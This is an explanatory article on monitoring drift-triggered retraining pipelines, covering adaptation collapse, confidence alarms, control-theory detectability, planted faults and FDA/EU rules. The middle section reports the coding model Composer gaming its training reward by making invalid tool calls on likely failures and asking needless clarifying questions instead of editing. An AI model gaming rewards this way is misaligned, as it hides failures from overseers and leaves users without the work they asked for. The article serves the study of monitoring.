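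Confidence can keep rising while accuracy falls. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation methods on streams of 7.5 million images whose distortions changed gradually, such as from fog to rain. They say a method has collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. The table gives average accuracy for some of the methods at three levels of difficulty.

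| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA restores a small fraction of the original weights at each step. ETA learns only from confident predictions that differ from earlier ones, and EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. RDumb adapts much as ETA does but restores all the original weights every 1,000 steps.

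ETA had shown no sign of collapse on an older benchmark a tenth as long, where it beat EATA by 2 percentage points. That trial, too, ended before failure could show. EATA did not collapse in the tests above, but it did with a vision transformer, a different type of network. Its accuracy on the medium streams was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation.

Press and colleagues also examined the weights of a collapsing model. The weights grow steadily but become very large only after accuracy has collapsed, too late to serve as a warning.

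RDumb's resets work because ETA adapts fast. ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new distortion after about 12,500 images, and RDumb resets it only every 64,000. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds the same long-run decline in several newer methods and under other kinds of shift. It argues against resets, though, because accuracy drops sharply after each one and the best interval probably varies from case to case.

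### Restoring a confidence alarm

Press and colleagues did not test alarms, but Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) did in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, using a stream of images with gradually increasing noise. Their simplest alarm treated the model's uncertainty (1 minus its highest predicted probability) as if it were the error. They tried it with Tent and without adaptation, using two measures of error. In three of these four cases, it failed to detect that the error had exceeded its limit.

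Adaptation can't explain all three failures, because at least one involved the model that did not adapt. Models are often too confident about unfamiliar inputs, even without being updated.

Schirmer and colleagues' remedy uses 1,000 labelled cases from before the shift. After each update, the current model scores these cases again, and the monitor chooses the level of uncertainty that best separates the model's errors from its correct answers. It then counts how many live cases exceed that level. When the measure is the error rate, the average rate so far is at least roughly

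(share of live cases above the current level) − (share of labelled cases that were above the original level but correct)

If 30% of live cases are above the level and the second share is 5%, the error rate is at least about 25%. The alarm fires when this lower bound, after an allowance for chance, exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance, usually 5 percentage points.

In the fraud example, where an update tripled the log-odds, this procedure would completely undo the damage. A level previously set at a score of 70% would move to 93%, and the monitor would flag the same payments as before.

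With severe noise, the alarm fired within 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison. It did not fire on unchanged images, or on satellite images whose gradual drift did not raise the error beyond the tolerance. Schirmer and colleagues also forced Tent to collapse by making its updates far too large. The model soon put every image in the same class, and the alarm fired shortly afterwards. The method presumably works here because a collapsed model also fails on the labelled cases, so the monitor would count nearly every live case as a probable error.

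The remedy did not work for every method. Some methods adapt only the last layer of the network and rescale it at each step, which makes the model's uncertainty similar for all inputs. Errors then no longer stand out, and under a severe shift the alarm failed, an unintended effect of the rescaling. Using the distance between an input and the nearest class in the network's internal representation instead gave much tighter bounds.

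The bound also depends on an assumption about how often live cases are uncertain but correct, or confident but wrong, and checking it requires live labels. The assumption held in nearly all the tests, but a valid bound can still be too low to be useful. If thieves find purchases that the fraud model confidently scores as safe, the 1,000 old cases won't include any of them, and the alarm won't go off as losses grow.

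### Failures that leave the sample

A monitor also loses sensitivity if failures drop out of the data it uses to compute its metric. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 100 tasks. If 15 of those failures end in a technical error and the monitor discards their records, the measured failure rate is 5 out of 85, or 5.9%. An alarm set at 10% will stop, even though the model may be no better.

This happened in the training of Composer, a model that writes and edits code in the programming tool Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains the model on live use. The company converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, runs a set of tests, and deploys the new version if there are no significant regressions. A full cycle takes about five hours.

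Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and training taught it to do so. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

A second, less obvious problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer could avoid any penalty for bad code by asking the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking too many. The share of responses with edits began to fall, and Jackson and colleagues say it would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

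Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating harder to get away with, because real users notice when the work isn't done and each attempt becomes a bug report. This is plausible for the missing edits, since a programmer who wanted code can see that they got a question instead. It is less reassuring for a bank, whose customers can't tell that a fraud model no longer detects a certain kind of fraud.

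The fraud pipeline's monitor could miss failures in much the same way. Suppose the bank sends payments with uncertain scores to human reviewers and leaves them out of the missed-fraud rate. A new model that refers twice as many payments would then have a lower rate, even if the reviewers were overwhelmed and approved many of the frauds. An alarm on the share of excluded payments would reveal this without labels.

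### Whether it has happened in production

There appears to be no published case of a production pipeline in which retraining triggered by drift stopped the pipeline's own monitor from detecting problems. Cursor's Composer comes closest, but Cursor retrains it continuously rather than on an alarm, and it was the training reward, not a drift monitor, that stopped registering the failures. Separate monitoring of edits still worked.

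The absence of reported cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. A blind monitor raises no alarm, so operators would need some other check to discover the fault, and a company that found one would have little reason to publish it. The problem may still be rare, because many pipelines retrain on a schedule, and many others have monitors that retraining can't change or people who would notice the losses.

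Press and colleagues show that a model can deteriorate while its training raises its confidence, and Schirmer and colleagues show that a simple confidence alarm can miss rising error. Neither study uses an alarm to trigger retraining, so neither shows a loop settling on a model because the monitor no longer detects the model's errors.

### Accident or selection

A monitor can lose sensitivity without the loop having selected for the loss. A supplier might change a data format and break the feed of customer disputes. A pipeline might replace its reference data at every retraining, whether or not this quiets the alarm. Such losses would happen just as often if the alarm controlled nothing.

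Selection can favour a loss of sensitivity through retention or steering, which correspond to the filter and the seeker described earlier. Retention happens when retraining damages some monitors by chance, and the models paired with them stay longer because they trigger fewer alarms. Ashby's switch is an example, since nothing steered it towards the position where it stopped. Steering happens when the search itself produces insensitive monitors more often because they improve the result. Composer's broken tool calls are a comparable case involving a training reward.

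A company with many pipelines could measure the effect of selection by retraining a random half of them when the alarm goes off and the rest on a schedule with the same average number of replacements. After some years, it would test the sensitivity of all the monitors, for example with planted faults. Accidental losses of sensitivity would be about equally common in both groups, but selection would cause additional losses in the group retrained on alarms.

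In the earlier invented example, 5% of newly installed models came with a nearly blind monitor. With 100 pipelines in each group, a little under 30 monitors in the alarm group would be nearly blind after five years, compared with about five in the scheduled group. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large.

To distinguish retention from steering, the company would have to test each monitor when its model is installed. Under retention alone, the share of blind monitors among new models stays at 5%, the same as among models trained with the alarm disconnected. Steering raises that share, but the increase is harder to detect because reliably telling 5% from 10% takes more than 400 models in each group.

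Testing monitors at installation also avoids mistaking deterioration for selection. Monitors can lose sensitivity with age as data feeds break and formats change, so the oldest models may have the least sensitive monitors even if sensitivity had no effect on how long the models stayed in use.

A company that can't run such an experiment could look at which faults its monitor misses. Accidental damage is not especially likely to affect detection of the faults that used to set off the alarm. A loop that habituates loses its response to those faults first, and may still react strongly to a new kind of fault. This pattern is not conclusive evidence of habituation, since an employee who turns off the noisiest alarms by hand would also produce it. The record of changes to the monitor's settings should show whether anyone did.

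## How to check that a quiet alarm means a working model

Control engineers face a version of the same problem and have solved part of it mathematically. A controller is a device or program that keeps a machine near a desired state, as an autopilot does with an aircraft. In adaptive switching control, a program called the supervisor switches between candidate controllers until the measured performance is acceptable. The supervisor could in principle settle on a controller that lets the machine run out of control while the measurements look fine.

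### Cost detectability

The supervisor gives each candidate a score, called its cost, and replaces the active controller when another candidate's cost is lower by a set margin. Unlike Ashby's relay, it can score a controller without switching it on. For each candidate, it calculates the command that would have produced exactly the recorded data if that candidate had been active all along. One suitable cost is the largest value so far of

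(size of the machine's errors and control signals) / (size of the calculated command)

A very large ratio means that, under this candidate, a small command would have led to a violent response.

*Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems* (Wang, Paul and colleagues, 2005) calls a cost and a list of candidate controllers cost-detectable if, for any machine, whenever switching eventually stops, the final controller's cost stays bounded if and only if the recorded data are consistent with stability. A system is stable if its response never exceeds a fixed multiple of the command plus a constant. If the loop is unstable, the cost must therefore eventually exceed any threshold, whichever controller is active.

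They prove that a cost function like the one above has this property if the calculation of the command is stable for every candidate. For linear controllers with fixed settings, this condition is also necessary. If the cost function has the property and at least one candidate can stabilise the machine, the supervisor switches only a finite number of times and the system is stable.

The proof of necessity includes a case where detection fails because an unstable calculation lets the calculated command grow at the same rate as the machine's response. Suppose the response doubles every second, from 3 to 6 to 12, and the calculated command goes from 1 to 2 to 4. Their ratio stays at 3, so the cost function stays finite while the machine runs out of control. Reference data that follow the drift hide a change in the same way, because they shift along with the data they are compared with.

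Even when its costs react to a failure, a supervisor can still choose a bad controller if its rule for choosing a replacement favours one. *Stability and Convergence in Adaptive Systems* (Stefanovic, Wang and Safonov, 2004) describes a simulation with two controllers. Each came with a mathematical model of the machine, and the cost measured how badly that model predicted the machine's behaviour. The controller with the better-fitting model destabilised the machine. Both costs quickly became enormous, but the supervisor compared them only with each other and chose the destabilising controller. With a cost based on calculated commands, it chose the right one.

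### How far the result carries over to learned models

The guarantee covers only responses that grow without limit. Model B, which blocks 7,560 honest payments a day, is stable in this sense and could go on blocking them for years. The supervisor can also score every candidate on the same record, whereas a bank can't score a new fraud model on payments that the old one blocked.

Wang, Paul and colleagues also assume a finite list of controllers. Stefanovic, Paul and Safonov extend the approach to infinitely many controllers in *Safe Adaptive Switching Through Infinite Controller Set*, but at least one must still work. Nobody can guarantee that next month's retraining will produce a model that works.

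The original guarantee has no deadline either, so a poor controller can stay in place indefinitely if the commands never expose its fault. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (2026) gives a test for linear systems that works in limited time. The test predicts the output assuming the active controller's model is correct, then flags the controller if the real output is too far from the prediction. With a long enough record, it catches a destabilising controller with at least 40% probability and rarely flags the correct one. If repeated tests were independent, nine would reduce the chance of missing a destabilising controller to about 1%.

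Detectability still depends on both the measurement and the candidates. For example, the missed-fraud rate is a fairly good alarm metric only if retraining can't produce a model like B. Engineers can therefore list the ways a retrained model could fail and identify which measured quantity would have to leave its range in each case. If a failure wouldn't force any measured quantity out of range, they need another check for it.

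### A reference and a monitor that stay fixed

The simplest protection is to keep one set of reference data from a time when people had examined the model, and a monitor that the retraining program can read but not change. The monitor should use only quantities that exist for every model, such as payments, decisions and disputes, because otherwise a new model with different features could force a change to it.

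A fixed reference costs almost nothing to store, but it keeps raising the alarm after a harmless change. If customers have permanently moved to online shopping, someone has to decide that the new pattern is normal and approve a new reference. A bank can keep a moving reference for daily work and use the fixed one to measure how much the data and decisions have changed since the last approval.

As a compromise, Sadeghian and colleagues update the baseline of their check for faulty data only with cases that pass the check. This keeps a sudden fault from becoming the new baseline, but a slow change could still shift it, because each small step passes.

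A fixed monitor still misses whatever it was not built to measure. If it never measured blocked honest payments, protecting it from retraining will not help with model B.

### Planted faults

A direct way to measure a monitor's sensitivity is to plant faults and count how many set off the alarm. If sensitivity has fallen to 50%, the monitor has a 0.5⁵, or 3%, chance of catching all of five planted faults. At 90% sensitivity, the chance is 59%, so one miss in five is only weak evidence of damage. Catching all five also leaves the sensitivity uncertain. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least 90%, a bank would need to plant 29 faults and have the monitor catch them all.

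The bank could feed altered data to a copy of the monitor, so that the faults don't reach customers or the training data. But a copy doesn't test the live feed of disputes, where the damage may be. Testing the live feed takes more effort, because employees would need to create about 40 test payments a day, dispute them, and remove them before the next retraining. Model A already misses 60 frauds a day, and about 40 more would be needed to push the rate above 10 per 10,000 approved payments.

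The choice of faults matters more than their number, because planting only obvious faults can make a data check look nearly perfect. Sadeghian and colleagues planted two kinds in a stream of flight data. In one, they replaced feature values with random ones, and their data check flagged 99.9% of the affected cases. In the other, they changed the units in part of the data and deleted some values, keeping the changes small enough to pass the check. It flagged only 0.5% of these cases, although the fault raised the model's error by 4.1 percentage points. A detector based on errors reacted only after 4,167 cases.

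### Letting some blocked payments through

Labels for blocked payments are harder to get, because the bank has to let some of those payments through. It could, for example, approve a random 1% of the payments the model would have blocked.

| Average per day | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the model would block | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Payments released at random | 10 | 80 |
| Frauds among the released payments | 4.4 | 4.4 |
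| Share of released payments that are fraudulent | 44% | 5.5% |

After ten days, the bank would have about 44 frauds among 100 released payments with model A, and the same number among 800 with model B. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference. The bank would still have to wait for the disputes, but it could then tell the two models apart, which it could never do from the missed-fraud rate. Releasing these payments would let through about four extra frauds a day, on top of the 60 that either model already misses.

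The released payments can also be used for training if each one counts as 100. In the earlier example, the model kept blocking purchase categories that thieves had abandoned. With random release, about ten payments a day from each of these categories would go through. After a month, the bank would have about 300 labels per category, showing that nearly all these purchases were now honest.

Thieves could try to exploit the release by making repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of release, a thief who makes 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success. The bank can reduce this risk by choosing at random once per card instead of once per payment, though a thief with 100 stolen cards would still have the same odds. It could also release only small payments, but then it would learn nothing about blocks on large ones.

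Withholding treatment to test a model is often unacceptable in medicine. A hospital can't, for example, leave a random 1% of high-risk patients untreated for sepsis to find out whether its predictions are still right. It might be able to randomise treatment for patients near the threshold, if doctors are unsure whether treatment helps them, but that wouldn't check the model for the patients at highest risk.

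### Varying the conditions

Ashby's reasoning suggests another check, which is to test the model in several environments. Blind search is far too slow at finding a field that is stable in all of them, but a field that survives is more trustworthy, because failing in any one environment would have removed it.

A bank can use this by testing each new model on last December's payments, on a holiday week with many foreign purchases, and on data with a simulated currency fault. It can also rotate the metric it monitors, for example by checking the number of missed frauds one week, their value the next, and the share of blocked payments in the third. Model B would fail in the third week at the latest. Checking all three every week would catch it sooner, so rotation makes sense mainly for expensive checks, such as employee reviews of a few hundred decisions.

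Adding conditions also means rejecting more models. If a good model passes each of three independent tests 90% of the time, it passes all three only 73% of the time. Old conditions can be misleading too, since a model that is excellent at catching this year's fraud may fail on methods thieves no longer use.

### Running out of retries

If a pipeline keeps retraining until a candidate passes the acceptance test, a bad model may eventually get through. Operators can therefore limit the number of tries, after which the old model stays and a person takes over. In the earlier example, half of the alarms came from new kinds of fraud, for which 58% of candidates passed, and half from faulty data, for which 14% passed. With a limit of three tries, a person would handle 7% of the alarms from new fraud and 64% of those from faulty data. About nine in ten of the cases that reach a person would therefore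 involve faulty data, which more retraining would not fix.

The limit would still miss 36% of the alarms from faulty data, because one of the first three candidates would pass. Most of those candidates would not behave as intended. Waiting for a person also lets the old model go on missing fraud.

The limit should apply to each alarm separately. In Dasari's experiment, the limit covered the whole stream, and false alarms sometimes used up every allowed retraining before the real drift arrived.

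### Retraining, alerting or rolling back

Sadeghian and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a set of rules called RAR, for retrain, alert, rollback:

- Retrain if a drift detector has fired, at least 70% of the labels for the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points.
- Alert a person and keep the old model if the detector has fired but too few labels have arrived or accuracy has not fallen enough. Weaker signs of trouble also lead to an alert.
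- Roll back to the old model if a new one does clearly worse on trial, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives data that look corrupt.

In the trial, the new model first handles 20% of the cases until 300 of them have labels, then all cases until another 600 have labels. It becomes permanent only if it wins by a sufficient margin on the cases where exactly one of the two models was right.

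After a rollback, RAR suspends retraining. If corrupt data caused the rollback, the suspension ends once 200 cases in a row look clean, or after a time limit. If a poor model caused it, the suspension is shorter, and a severe loss of accuracy can end it early.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on 13 data streams, with labels arriving 800 cases late. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions. The table gives this score per 100 cases for four streams, with each retraining penalized as much as one wrong prediction.

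| Stream | Never retrain | Retrain on a schedule | Retrain on every drift alarm | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 40.8 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 64.1 |
| Insect sensors, abrupt changes | 48.3 | 54.6 | 52.6 | 53.4 |
| Flights with the subtle fault | 54.1 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 55.9 |
| Poker hands, minimal drift | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |

They had expected RAR to do best overall, but with this penalty for retraining, one of the two simpler retraining policies had the highest score, or tied for it, on every stream. RAR beat all three alternatives in the table on only four of the 13 streams, and only when the penalty for one retraining exceeded that for about 41 to 237 wrong predictions, depending on the stream. When it exceeded that for roughly 1,000 to 2,000, never retraining was better than RAR.

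Much of RAR's disadvantage came from its trials. Removing the trials, and with them the rollbacks, raised its score on 11 of the 13 streams, because the trials had rejected many models that would have been improvements. Feng and colleagues likewise found that approving every update worked best with their growing dataset. On the flight data with the subtle fault, RAR rolled back at least one model after the fault began in 22 of 30 runs, yet in all 30 it scored lower than retraining on every alarm.

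RAR did avoid premature retraining. On one stream with abrupt drift, it retrained twice before the drift, while the policy that retrained on every alarm did so 17 times, although some of those retrainings may have been responses to real changes in the original data. RAR's rule for ending a suspension also worked on a stream where real drift began 500 cases after the corrupt data ended. In all 30 runs, RAR's suspension had ended by the time the drift began, while a fixed suspension of 5,000 cases was still in force. Accuracy was 67% with RAR's rule and 62% with the fixed suspension. Sadeghian and colleagues built this stream to produce the effect, so it doesn't show how often the rule would help.

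These results show how much caution lowers the score when every label arrives and every error counts equally. In this experiment, a fraud model like B would have lost points for each honest payment it blocked, so the results can't show how much trials and alerts help against a fault that the score leaves out. RAR would also be slow at a bank. It waits for labels before training and again in each stage of the trial, so a ten-day label delay would mean about 30 days of waiting in total.

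### What the FDA and the EU require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since adopted a version of the procedure it had proposed for medical software that updates itself. Once the agency has authorised a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan, the planned updates need no new applications (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The agency first finalised its guidance in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). The current version, from August 2025, is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and their effects.

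In the earlier version, the FDA asks for acceptance criteria set in advance and test data independent of the training data, generally from different sites. It also expects most changes to the plan itself to need a new submission. An automatic loop could therefore replace a model under an authorised plan, but it could not loosen the test that models must pass.

US law also provides a fixed reference. Manufacturers often get a device approved by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes were made under that plan. This limits bio-creep, because the reference changes only after the agency has reviewed the modified device.

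The earlier version covers fully automatic updates but commits the FDA only to considering them, and it suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan, for instance by failing to meet the performance criteria, may face seizure of the device or a court order.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops. The article doesn't prescribe a particular check. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 15 would cover a lender's model but not the fraud model in the running example. These duties do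 not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Whether a check can stay independent

Each of these checks could become one more metric for the loop to satisfy. For example, suppose the pipeline tuned its models to raise the share of frauds among payments released at random. It might produce a model that blocks only the 200 payments it is surest about, 180 of them fraudulent. The share would be 90%, twice that of model A, but the model would miss 320 frauds a day. The original alarm would catch this model, but another might satisfy both metrics.

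Overfitting to reused test data is a related problem. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an experiment where repeated retraining and testing on one small dataset pushed the measured AUC well above the true one. Thresholdout, the algorithm behind Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, reduced this bias but made the estimates less certain. Fresh data would also help, but only against overfitting to particular cases. The model in the example above could still exploit the metric, even though the bank releases different payments every day.

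A bank gains nothing from a check it never acts on, but if it removes a model because of a bad result, it has used the check to select models. This is a problem for the usual reply, that a check keeps its value if nobody uses it for selection. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from their agents for that reason, and they needed a separate test once they had used the benchmark to choose among methods.

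A check loses its value faster when more information about its results reaches the retraining program. If the program receives a detailed score every night, it can learn to raise that score. It can learn very little from a yearly audit that ends in a pass or a fail, with the details going only to people who can stop the pipeline or repair the monitor. If those people keep adjusting the pipeline until the audit passes, they become part of the loop too, so they need new planted faults after each repair.
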